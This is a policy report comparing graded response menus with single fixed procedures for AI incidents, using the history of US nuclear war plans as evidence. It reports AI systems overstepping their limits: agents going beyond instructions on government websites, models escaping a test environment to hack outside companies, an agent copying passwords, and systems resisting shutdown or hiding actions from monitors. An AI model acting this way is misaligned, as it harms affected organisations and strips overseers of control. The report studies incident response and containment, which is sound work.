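# Graded Response Options or One Fixed Procedure for AI Incidents: Which Limits Escalation?

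## What is being compared, and what counts as escalation?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, through accident, misuse or acting outside its operators' control. Governments and AI developers write plans for such events, using two basic designs. A fixed procedure has one prepared response, which officials either carry out or do not. A graded menu has several prepared responses in order of severity. A tier is a level of the menu or the class of incidents that belongs at that level.

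Supporters of graded menus expect them to prevent needless shutdowns, while critics fear that a mild first step is easier to take and that further steps will follow. American nuclear strategists have argued over much the same question since the 1960s. No study has directly compared graded menus with a fixed procedure for AI incidents, so the available evidence is indirect and comes from nuclear planning, experiments, and other fields that have tried both.

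### One incident under two plans

Suppose a company sells an AI agent service, software that reads files, sends messages and runs programs on a customer's network with little supervision. Hospitals, banks, water utilities and tens of thousands of ordinary firms use it. One morning several unrelated customers report that agents have opened user accounts nobody asked for and copied passwords to outside servers. By nine o'clock the company has confirmed the reports, but nobody knows the cause. The company has also called the national cybersecurity agency, which has the legal power to make it restrict or suspend the service.

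The case is invented, but similar events happened in 2026. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they reposted already public information elsewhere on the internet. No nonpublic information appears to have leaked, but OpenAI warned the agencies and paused training of its latest models.

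Under a fixed procedure, the only order the agency can give is to suspend the service everywhere. The procedure has a trigger, a condition that either puts a response into effect or allows officials to decide whether to use it. Here the trigger might be confirmed unauthorised actions on the networks of two unrelated customers. Officials spend the first hour establishing whether those actions occurred. If they did and officials give the order, the company cuts off every customer, and the rest of the morning is spent dealing with the consequences. Hospitals fall back on older software, banks start to build a backlog, and investigators examine agents that have stopped acting. Nobody debates how severe the response should be. But if the agency's director thinks a worldwide suspension is too much, the only prepared alternative is to do nothing, and staff must improvise anything in between.

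The menu for the same service has four tiers:

1. Watch closely. The service keeps running while the company records what the agents do and shares the records with the agency.
2. Restrict functions. Agents lose the abilities they appear to be misusing, such as opening accounts or contacting outside servers, and keep the rest.
3. Suspend in affected sectors. Hospitals and banks, say, lose the service, and other customers keep it.
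4. Suspend everywhere.

Under this plan, officials need more information before they can act. To use the second tier, they need to know which functions the agents are misusing, and to use the third, they need to know which sectors are affected. At ten o'clock they might restrict functions, because every report so far involves new accounts and outside servers. At noon a hospital reports altered patient records, and they have to decide again. They don't have to take the tiers in order, and could have gone straight to the fourth at nine.

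The first three tiers are all middle options, meaning responses between doing nothing and the most severe response available, though watching closely is not far from doing nothing. AI companies already use middle options on their own systems. Anthropic cut live internet access for its internal evaluations after its model Claude exploited security flaws and submitted an unauthorised form, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training but continued work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

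Whether a middle option makes the overall response milder depends on what officials would have done without it. Restricting functions is substitution down if they would otherwise have suspended the service everywhere, and substitution up if they would otherwise have done nothing. The company receives the same order in both cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened instead. Much of the disagreement about graded options is over which substitution happens more often.

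### How many responses, and who decides

People arguing about fixed procedures tend to conflate two design choices: how many responses a plan contains, and whether a response follows from its trigger without anyone deciding. These choices are separate, since a fixed procedure can require a director's signature and a graded menu can run automatically if each tier has its own threshold. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) make this point in *Deployment Corrections* about their own menu of restrictions for AI models already in use, which runs from blocking single users to full shutdown. They explain that developers can impose the restrictions by hand or set them to trigger automatically. They see a case for automatic triggers where a failure moves fast or a company has promised in advance to act at a certain threshold, but they want people to be able to step in where the monitoring misses something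 or the decision needs careful thought.

| | Automatic: the trigger sets off the response | Discretionary: a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **One response** | A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. *Agent service:* two confirmed reports cut off every customer at once. | The first American general war plan, close to a single all-out attack, which a president could order or withhold. *Agent service:* the director signs a worldwide suspension or does not. |
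| **Several responses** | American stock-market halts, which last longer when prices fall further. *Agent service:* each rise in the number of affected customers sets off the next tier. | Later American war plans, with smaller strikes added. *Agent service:* the director picks one of four tiers. |

Both examples in the automatic column are circuit breakers, which are automatic halts triggered when a measured value crosses a threshold and designed for people to reset quickly. A circuit breaker may have one level or several.

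Some real arrangements fall between the columns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People are still involved, but the default when they are unsure is to pause. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, from suspending one account to shutting a system down. It therefore belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, although its name suggests a single automatic response.

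The nuclear plans also belong in the discretionary column, although a list of numbered strike options can look automatic. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the United States' general plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. In the 1970s planners began adding limited nuclear options, which were prepared strikes far smaller than the main war plan and meant to leave the enemy a reason to stop. All of these attacks were pre-planned, in that staff officers had picked the targets and assigned the weapons long before any crisis, but none was pre-committed, that is, bound in advance to follow once its trigger was met. A president still had to choose. The nuclear record is therefore evidence about giving a decision-maker more options. It is much weaker evidence about automatic triggers, and it cannot support the case for an automatic ladder of AI responses.

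### Four kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study written for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. This definition assumes a conflict with participants, but an AI incident may have no opposing party. This report therefore uses "escalation" more broadly to mean a rise in the severity or scope of a confrontation or of a response. It distinguishes four kinds, because a plan can reduce one and make another worse.

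An **overreaction** is a response that does more harm than it could reasonably be expected to prevent, given what officials knew when they acted. Suppose they see a one in ten chance that the agents are part of a spreading attack that would do $5 billion of damage, and believe a suspension would stop it. The expected harm from the attack is $500 million. A suspension that costs customers $2 billion is then an overreaction, even if the attack turns out to be real, while one that costs $200 million is not, even if the cause turns out to be a harmless bug. The harm from a response can be large. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that a full shutdown can break the products that other firms have built on a model, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths.

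**A hostile reaction from an opponent.** A government can provoke its opponent on purpose, but it can also do so unknowingly, because provocation depends on what the opponent sees as escalation. In 1995, for purely operational reasons, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target in western Bosnia. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took the first use of such missiles in that war as a major escalation. Morgan and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, and they point out that threats cannot deter it, since the side that escalates does not know it is doing so. (They reserve "accidental" escalation for unintended actions, such as bombing the wrong target.) In the agent-service case, officials might block traffic to the servers that received the passwords. If those servers belong to a foreign government's contractor, that government may see the block as an accusation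 or an attack.

**Spread to other states.** Military writers call the geographic spread of a war horizontal escalation and a rise in its intensity vertical escalation. At the outbreak of the First World War, Germany had a fixed mobilisation plan that required its army to cross into Belgium and seize the transport hub of Liège, which would activate Britain's treaty commitment to defend Belgium. Keeping Britain out was a central aim of German diplomacy. The chancellor could decide whether to carry out the plan but did not know what was in it. According to Morgan and colleagues, only the army could have told him that mobilising meant marching into Belgium. An AI response can cross borders without any hostility, as when a suspension ordered by one government also cuts off hospitals in allied countries. In the most extreme cases, where an AI system is entrenched in several countries, Gruetzemacher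 (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects that stopping it would require either coordination between states or violations of their sovereignty.

**Measures that prove hard to lift.** Morgan and colleagues compare escalation to crossing a steep slope with the worst outcome at the bottom, since in war it is usually easier to escalate than to de-escalate. They object to the ladder that strategists often picture because nobody can fall up a ladder. Responses to AI incidents can also be easier to escalate than to reverse. Gruetzemacher contrasts circuit breakers with stepwise measures against a hostile AI system. Officials would keep the stepwise measures in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, which may take a long time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use internet-connected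 tools. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time, and in mid-August a significant number were still on hold. That delay may have been right, because lifting a measure before anyone has dealt with the cause restores the original risk. A restriction is more worrying when it stays because no one can say what proof would be enough, or because no official wants to be responsible for lifting it.

These four do not necessarily change together. For example, a worldwide suspension that ends after six hours may be severe but provoke nobody, and a modest restriction on one function may still be in force three years later even if it was proportionate when it was imposed.

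### The cost of doing too little

Under-reaction is also a failure, because if avoiding escalation were the only aim, the best plan would always be to do nothing. Officials under-react when they choose a mild response, or none, although a stronger one would have done more good than harm. In the invented case, they are still watching closely at noon while agents copy passwords from a water utility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a version of this problem for AI policy in general. Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

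Companies may find it harder to act as more people depend on their systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that hardly any other products relied on either by then, and worry that developers will hesitate longer over models that many businesses have built into their work.

Having too few options can cause both under-reaction and over-reaction. Morgan and colleagues describe an "escalation dilemma", in which a state with no proportionate reply must either leave a painful blow unanswered or respond with something much worse. A fixed procedure can put officials in that position, which is a serious argument for middle options. But adding options doesn't necessarily cure under-reaction, because officials with four tiers can settle on the first and stay there. There is also no agreed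 point at which they should move to a higher tier. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

### Where an incident comes from

AI incidents have four main sources, and the source affects which kinds of escalation are possible.

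An accident involves no hostile intent. *Google agents attack outside companies* (Gibson, 2026) reported that a Google model under test, told to attack a fictional company, attacked real ones. In human misuse, someone wants the harm. *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described an AI agent, stripped of its safeguards, that reportedly breached a European telecom provider and reached a database holding millions of patient records.

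The third source is an AI system that acts against its operators, for instance by resisting shutdown or hiding what it does from monitors. From the outside, this can be hard to distinguish from an accident. A model that breaks out of a test environment may be working against its operators, or it may be pursuing its assigned task by a route they failed to block. The fourth source is a rival state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A state can also work through criminals, which makes this source harder to separate from misuse.

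Loss of control is narrower than any of these. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. An agent that ignores a stop command does not qualify if staff can unplug its server. The system need not be hostile, and Gruetzemacher includes accidental cases, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. Other definitions are much broader. The AI Kill Switch Act would count any large AI system that pursues, outside testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The agent service might already be out of control at nine in the morning under the Act's definition, but it is far from it under the narrower one because the company can still switch it off.

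A purely accidental incident, such as a software bug, carries little risk of a hostile reaction unless the response itself offends someone. A thief or a foreign government can retaliate, and a capable AI system may adapt to whatever officials do. The officials in the invented case don't yet know which of these they are facing. A faulty update, a criminal with an administrator's password, agents working against the company and a foreign intelligence service could all leave the same trace in the logs: a few new accounts and some copied passwords.

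## What choices did the American nuclear war plan give a president?

The United States took about fifteen years to turn its nuclear war plan from something close to a fixed procedure into something like a set of graded options. In 1962, the Kennedy administration replaced a single all-out attack with five attack options, but the smallest still used thousands of weapons. Presidents did not get much smaller options for the country's long-range forces until the later 1970s.

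### One target list

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, planned its own nuclear strikes. American commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned theirs separately and often chose the same targets. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) merged these plans and took effect in April 1961. It was called SIOP-62, after the 1962 fiscal year. Planners started with a catalogue of more than 80,000 possible targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and cut it to 3,729. The list included both military sites and cities because President Eisenhower had accepted official advice that attacking only one or the other would have shortcomings.

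Officers briefed President Kennedy on the plan on 13 September 1961. The text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), lists 14 "options", which were really stages of readiness. Option 1 was the force that could launch at once, with 1,685 weapons. Each later option added the bombers and missiles that crews could prepare with more warning, up to option 14, which had 3,267 weapons. Every option used the same target list. A larger force reached further down the list and struck the most important targets again in case the first weapons had failed. The size of the attack therefore depended mainly on how much warning the United States had, and much less on how severe a response the president wanted.

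Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives estimates of 108 million deaths in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland. China might not have been in the war. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the head of the Marine Corps objected that the plan did not distinguish between communist countries that were fighting the United States and those that were not.

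The plan let Kennedy spare the Soviet Union's eastern European allies, apart from their air defences, and he could in principle have ordered that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned him of "grave risks" if he left targets out. Bombers in the later waves relied on earlier ones to destroy the air defences along their routes, and staff had no quick way to rework the plan once the order had gone out. Most of the weapons he held back might be destroyed on the ground. The Joint Chiefs also doubted that Soviet leaders could tell an attack on military targets from a total one, since so many bases lay near cities and fallout would spread from all of them. They argued too that commanders under nuclear attack would need a simple plan, and that too many options would add to the confusion.

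This is a serious case for a fixed procedure, but much of it depended on the weapons of 1961. Bombers on runways were easy to destroy, so holding them back was dangerous. Missiles in submarines and underground silos were much harder to destroy, so waiting became less risky as the United States built more of them. The argument about confusion remained valid for longer, because command centres were still vulnerable.

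### Kaysen's objections

Eight days before the briefing, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Kennedy's national security adviser, had criticised the plan in the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). The Soviet Union was then threatening Western access to West Berlin, and Kaysen thought SIOP-62 was poorly suited to two situations the president might face in the crisis.

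If officials launched the bombers on a false alarm, they could recall them at any point up to a line about six hours' flight from base. After landing, the bombers would need about eight hours before they could take off again. In the worst case, more than half of the force would have been in the air. The aircraft that had stayed on the ground would be little help, because planners had assigned them targets on the assumption that the first wave had already struck. Kaysen feared that officials who knew all this would be reluctant to accept that an alarm was false.

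The other situation was a defeat on the ground. American plans for Berlin called for a series of increasingly large ground operations, and Kaysen asked what would happen if Soviet forces defeated each one. The next prepared step was an attack that would kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population if only the alert force launched, and 54 per cent if the whole force did. He doubted that a president would order this after three divisions were driven back at the East German border. If the president did order it, the attack was so large that the Soviets would see it coming and fire back.

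Kaysen sketched a much smaller attack. Some 55 bombers would fly in low and scattered to strike 88 aiming points at bomber bases and missile sites, and he expected at least 41 to reach their targets. He estimated that this first raid would kill fewer than a million people, and perhaps not many more than 500,000. The United States would keep most of its weapons in reserve and tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that his cities were safe as long as he spared American ones.

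This was a plan to start a nuclear war, and the obvious objection is that a president might be more willing to start a smaller one. Kaysen answered that the alternative to "go" might be SIOP-62 rather than "no-go". He was assuming that the small attack would replace the large one (substitution down), yet he had just questioned whether a president would be ready to order the large attack. If the president would not have ordered it, the small attack would have replaced no attack (substitution up).

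Kennedy took up several of Kaysen's points. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) reports that the questions sent to the military on 19 September included whether an attack could leave out cities, China or the eastern European states. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied in October that flexibility was desirable but that American forces were too vulnerable for it, and he pointed to improvements in the next plan. Burr concludes that until that plan took effect, Kennedy had no military alternative to the massive attack.

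### Five options, all of them large

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted a plan that could spare cities at first and hold some weapons back to threaten them later. He reasoned that this would give the Soviets a motive to spare American cities. The Joint Chiefs sent planners new instructions in October 1961, and the resulting plan, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962. It was in force during the Cuban missile crisis that October.

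The planners divided their targets into three tasks, which later documents call ALPHA, BRAVO and CHARLIE. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, describes them as they stood under President Nixon:

- ALPHA covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, along with top military and political command centres.
- BRAVO covered other military forces outside cities, such as barracks and airfields.
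- CHARLIE covered nuclear forces inside cities and 70 per cent of urban industry.

The attack options were combinations of these tasks. Some were pre-emptive, meaning that the United States would strike first because it had intelligence of an imminent Soviet attack. The others were retaliatory, and a president could order them once radar had detected incoming missiles. Burr gives figures for 1971:

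| Option | Tasks | Weapons | Installations attacked | Weapons as a share of the largest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA | 3,200 | 1,700 | 76% |
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,500 | 2,200 | 83% |
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,200 | 6,500 | 100% |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,000 | 6,400 | 95% |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,200 | 2,100 | 76% |

The smallest option was thus roughly three quarters the size of the largest. The original version of SIOP-63 also included a retaliatory strike on nuclear forces alone, which does not appear among the 1971 options. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that Lemnitzer doubted anyone would ever use this option, and that planners were to assign forces to it last.

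A president could shrink any option with "withholds", instructions to leave out particular targets. He could spare the command centres in Moscow and Beijing, for example, to leave someone to negotiate with, or he could spare a whole country. But even the heaviest attack on China used only about 600 weapons, so the smallest option would still have sent at least 2,600 elsewhere if he left China out. The Strategic Air Command historians credited SIOP-63 with as many as 4,000 courses of action, presumably by counting every combination of options, withholds and readiness levels, but none was nearly as small as the 41-bomber attack in Kaysen's sketch.

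The number of options is therefore not very informative unless we also know how much they differ. Suppose officials could cut off 76, 83, 95 or 100 per cent of the AI agent service's customers. None of these four options would suit a fault confined to two hospitals.

How far apart the options were also depends on the measure. The smallest option in 1971 attacked only about a quarter as many installations as the largest, because a few weapons aimed at a city could hit many factories at once. The options that avoided cities would presumably also have killed far fewer people, which McNamara had wanted. But the Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy in 1961 that an attack on military targets alone would cause many millions of casualties, so a president who wanted to answer a limited attack with a limited one still had no suitable option in the SIOP.

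This arrangement lasted for years. When the Joint Chiefs drafted instructions for the next year's plan, they called their changes "minor in nature", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Burr (2007) finds in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that SIOP-63 shaped American war plans until the mid-1970s.

### The search for something smaller

President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, heard their first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. According to Burr, the options startled them, and they could not believe anyone would use such attacks in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia. In May Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the president's airborne command post. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon was clearly worried by the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths".

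Kissinger called the SIOP a "horror strategy", but he was less concerned that a president might use it than that a president would have no smaller option. In 1972 he warned of "being paralyzed in a crisis" because nobody had prepared one, and he wanted nuclear threats that an opponent would believe. Kaysen had presented a small strike as a replacement for a huge one. Kissinger wanted it partly for crises in which a president would otherwise do nothing, though the same set of options can serve both purposes.

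Progress was slow at first. The Joint Chiefs reported in 1969 that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger visited the Strategic Air Command in March 1970 to learn more, its commander noted afterwards that "certain aspects of the SIOP" had been deliberately left out of the briefings. Nixon showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger asked him that summer to order a study.

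The work picked up in 1972, when Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to lead a panel on whether the war plans were flexible enough for a crisis. The Foster panel proposed adding selective and limited options below the existing major attacks, in the hope of stopping a war early. Kissinger then ordered a wider review, National Security Study Memorandum 169 (NSSM 169), which Foster also chaired and which brought in the State Department and the CIA.

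His group reported in June 1973. The State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* noted that the smallest SIOP option in recent versions used 2,500 warheads. Regional commanders had their own plans for limited nuclear use, but no national policy governed them, and getting permission to carry them out was slow. The group wanted smaller options built around political aims, which would show restraint while threatening worse to come. It also wanted to spare the enemy's national command centres so that its leaders could see what had happened, hold back their forces and negotiate.

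Some officials doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, but Kissinger overrode them. On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, or NSDM 242, which ordered planners to prepare a wide range of limited options. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, had described the draft to him as a "major first step". In April the Pentagon followed with detailed employment guidance, that is, instructions on how planners should expect to use existing weapons. It called for four kinds of option:

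- **Major attack options** were massive attacks on the Soviet Union, China or both, much like the old SIOP options.
- **Selected attack options** were parts of a major attack that a president could order separately, such as strikes on one class of military target.
- **Limited nuclear options** were generally small strikes on fixed targets. Planners could prepare them in advance or draft them during a crisis.
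- **Regional nuclear options** normally used weapons already in the area to stop an advancing army, in support of conventional forces there.

The major and selected options went into SIOP-5, which took effect in early 1976. The limited and regional options stayed outside the SIOP, in the plans of individual commanders.

### What the planners could deliver

A command system has to do more to support graded options than to carry out a single order. Leaders can launch an all-out attack by getting one message through, but in a limited war they have to learn what each strike did, judge the reply, talk to the enemy and issue new orders, possibly for days. In 1969 Kissinger asked the Pentagon, in a request known as NSSM 64, how well American forces could do this. Burr recounts that the Pentagon found a "good capability" to carry out a pre-planned attack, but concluded that the command centres lacked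 the combination of survivability and capability that a limited nuclear war required. Neither the main centre at the Pentagon nor its backup at Fort Ritchie in Maryland would survive an attack, and the airborne command post could do only part of the job.

Planners had known of the problem for years. Vice Admiral E. H. Parker, deputy head of the SIOP staff until early 1962, did not trust communications to survive an attack and preferred to rely on commanders in the field to do their best with what they had. The Strategic Air Command historians acknowledged that this undermined SIOP-63, because selective strikes needed central control. McNamara's options were therefore least dependable during a nuclear war, when they were meant to be used.

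New options also took a long time to prepare. The NSSM 169 group estimated that turning its ideas into working plans would take 24 months, and SIOP-5 arrived about two years after Nixon's order. The earlier change to SIOP-63 shows why such work was slow. One aircraft might have a different target under each option, and planners had to assign targets for some 1,700 aircraft while making sure that no bomber flew into another's explosion. Limited options were quicker to assemble because staff could reuse pieces of the larger attacks. But those pieces had to be planned first, so improvising in a crisis still depended on years of preparation.

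The old plan had offered only strikes that seemed too large to use, but even Kissinger complained that many of the early new options were "too timid", according to a 1974 Pentagon memo quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*. He feared that a very mild strike would persuade the enemy to carry on, or to reply in kind.

In 1977, Brzezinski sent President Carter a Defence Department review of NSDM 242 and the plans that followed from it (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*). The review is the fullest official account of what the reform achieved. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, called the policy a major step and recommended keeping it. The review also confirmed that earlier presidents had little choice. The old options were "massive by any standard", and even attacks aimed only at military targets would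 have used several thousand weapons.

The new plan gave the president a much wider range of options, but most of the change was among the smallest attacks. Selected attack options were still "generally large-scale". For the largest attacks, NSDM 242 had told planners to target whatever the enemy would need to recover as a great power, rather than population and industry as such. Analysts found that this reduced expected Soviet deaths in an all-out war by only about two per cent, because government offices, factories and military headquarters are mostly where people live. That figure doesn't show how destructive the limited options would have been, and the government has not released their sizes.

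The limited options had a different weakness. They were supposed to persuade enemy leaders to stop, which depended on how those leaders interpreted a strike, but military planners had no agreed way to judge whether a given strike would persuade them. Planners did know how to estimate damage to an airfield or an army, so, according to the review, they mostly designed options for their military usefulness.

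NSDM 242 had called for exercises in which senior officials would practise using the menu, but Brzezinski told Carter that these "never took place" before Carter's administration began holding drills. The Defence Department admitted that it had no acceptable concept of how a president and the military staffs would work together as events unfolded. Brzezinski judged the procedure for a limited nuclear operation "not very realistic", especially because the Soviets said they preferred to attack command centres at the start of a war. He concluded that the United States had a doctrine and the ability to hit the targets, but lacked some of the defences that would make limited war practical.

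Since 1969, officials had improved the survivability of the command system. Carter had a list of approved limited options, and the Joint Chiefs had started simulating crises to familiarise senior people with them. But Burr dates the real availability of such options to the late 1970s and early 1980s, a decade or more after Nixon's first briefing, so a government can adopt graded options on paper long before its officials are able to use them.

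### After the SIOP

Carter's Presidential Directive 59 and Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 extended NSDM 242, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank. After the Cold War, General Lee Butler, who commanded the country's strategic forces, tried to cut the long target lists. The government renamed the SIOP in 2003, calling it OPLAN (operations plan) 8044.

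The National Institute for Public Policy finds that every later administration, Republican and Democratic, accepted the direction set in 1974 and that the basic framework has lasted. Officials therefore still plan for a range of nuclear responses. The detailed guidance on using nuclear weapons is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how small the smallest option is now or how much larger the next one is.

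## Did strategists have good reason to think graded options would limit a war?

American officials adopted smaller nuclear options in 1974 based on arguments they could not test. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, and none have since. Supporters claimed that an enemy would be less likely to attack if it believed the United States would reply, and that during a war, a small strike would give both sides a chance to stop. They had good grounds for the first claim. For the second, they could argue that a limited nuclear war was possible, but they had little evidence that it was likely.

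### A threat that nobody believes

James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, made the public case for graded options in his annual report of March 1974. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) reprints the main passages. He argued that the United States needed "options other than suicide or surrender". By then the Soviet Union had enough missiles to attack selected military targets and still threaten American cities. If it hit a few bases and killed relatively few civilians, a president who destroyed Soviet cities in return would invite the destruction of American ones. Schlesinger admitted that American officials themselves found it "difficult to believe" they would retaliate this way, so they could not count on the Soviets to believe it.

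Kissinger had been blunter at a White House meeting in August 1973. He said that Nixon had heard only about the main war plan and that "if that's all there is, he won't do it", according to the State Department's *Minutes of Verification Panel Meeting*.

The problem is worse when the threat is meant to protect an ally. In *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, Elbridge Colby, who later became the Pentagon's head of policy, asks whether Americans would invite nuclear strikes on their own country over a Baltic state or Taiwan. If the United States can use its nuclear weapons only in a massive attack, he argues, a rational opponent will discount the threat in any crisis short of the worst. (Colby is a grandson of William Colby, the CIA director who appears below.)

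Critics replied that a president is also more likely to carry out a believable threat. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official who campaigned for arms control, wrote in 1975 that flexibility "only makes it easier to pull the nuclear trigger". In *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?*, Costlow (2023) quotes Scoville and tries to answer him. Schlesinger answered that prepared options discourage nuclear war, and Elbridge Colby adds that having an option does not oblige anyone to use it. A president could still choose conventional weapons or retreat.

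These positions are compatible, because smaller options could make crises rarer by deterring attacks and also make nuclear use more likely in the crises that still happened. Nobody knew how large either effect was. Planners also considered using limited options before any Soviet nuclear attack. The NSSM 169 group, whose report the State Department has published, wrote that using nuclear weapons first, on a limited scale, might sometimes be the best course "in the face of grim alternatives". Such first use would be substitution up if the president would otherwise have kept the war conventional.

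Some of Kissinger's advisers worried about controlled escalation. In December 1973 Winston Lord, who ran the State Department's planning staff, sent him a paper that accepted the value of flexibility but warned that this approach might weaken deterrence, encourage officials to rely too much on nuclear forces, and make them overconfident that escalation would work in many kinds of crisis. According to Burr, Kissinger wrote on it, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

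Schlesinger offered a different defence in 1975. He argued that the country should keep limited options even if they had only a small chance of deterring an attack or ending a war early. This is persuasive if the options have no other drawbacks. But if they make a president more willing to start a nuclear war, as Lord's staff feared, a small chance of stopping one may not outweigh that risk.

### Leaving the enemy something to lose

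The theory of how a small strike might stop a war came largely from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining. In 1965 he criticised the idea of a single retaliatory blow that "spends all weapons, and all bargaining power". An enemy who has lost everything he values has no reason to hold back. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*, a recent case for using such options against China, quotes Schelling's related point that a threat works only with an implied promise. The enemy must believe he will be spared if he complies. A small strike leaves his cities standing, so he can still save them by stopping.

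Schelling also thought that an enemy could infer from a small first strike that the attacker did not want a large war. In a 1986 interview quoted by Costlow, he reasoned that no government expecting an all-out war would begin with a few weapons, because it would waste its chance to start that war on its own terms. He doubted that a nuclear war that began in one region would grow into a large intercontinental exchange.

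Planners tried to turn this theory into rules. At the August 1973 meeting, Brigadier General Jasper Welch said a limited strike should deny the enemy the gains of his current operation and make him fear worse to come, and do no more than those two purposes required. He said the difficulty was working out what the enemy was trying to achieve. The NSSM 169 group acknowledged that the approach assumed an enemy who had limited aims and would accept only limited losses. It might fail against one who would accept any loss or who lacked "the means to pause and reconsider".

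General John Meyer, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, doubted in April 1973 that Soviet leaders would see anything beyond "a few missiles" as limited, particularly in a crisis. His doubt is a problem for Schelling's inference, which depends on how the Soviets interpreted a strike. It also left planners few options, since they wanted strikes large enough to stop an army.

American leaders disagreed about what a given strike would convey. At a Pentagon breakfast on the morning of the August meeting, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw a clear distinction between attacking a third country and attacking the Soviet Union, which he thought would certainly risk general war. Schlesinger wasn't sure that a very limited strike on Soviet territory was more dangerous than destroying every airfield in Poland. He also said that if the United States destroyed Soviet targets along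 the Chinese border, Moscow might conclude that Washington had an alliance with China, whether or not one existed. The exchange is in the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973).

William Colby also warned that afternoon that the Soviets might attack before a limited American strike arrived. He believed they planned to launch a large strike, first in Europe, as soon as they saw signs that the United States was about to use nuclear weapons. He urged officials to tell them about the new policy in advance. Kissinger thought the Soviets would "be looking for excuses not to escalate". Colby replied that they could still escalate if they misread what they saw.

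Kissinger had made almost the same argument in a book in 1957, so he wasn't drawing on new knowledge of Soviet plans. The best American intelligence only partly supported him. According to Burr, the CIA expected in an August 1974 study that the Soviets would develop some capacity for limited nuclear operations in Europe or against China, but thought them less likely to adopt the idea for strikes between the two superpowers' homelands.

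The Soviet government publicly insisted that it would respond massively to any American nuclear strike. After the Cold War, former officials said the government had taken this position to strengthen deterrence. Costlow reports that they did not know what their leaders would have done, except meet and discuss the options. Their account weakens the claim that a massive reply was certain, but it offers little support for Kissinger's view either, because a meeting is useful only if the leaders survive, know what has happened and have time to talk.

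### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, set out the best-known version of graded escalation in *On Escalation* (1965). The book describes a ladder with 44 rungs, from a political crisis to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything they have. Kahn separated groups of rungs with thresholds that both sides would notice, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon or the first attack on a city. The ladder was supposed to help leaders see how far a conflict had gone and which limits the other side was still observing. A country that destroyed an airfield but left the nearest city alone would be telling its opponent that the city was still worth bargaining over.

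Kahn expected the first use of a nuclear weapon to frighten both sides so badly that they would very probably compromise and stop fighting soon afterwards. He did not think leaders would climb the escalation ladder steadily, one rung at a time.

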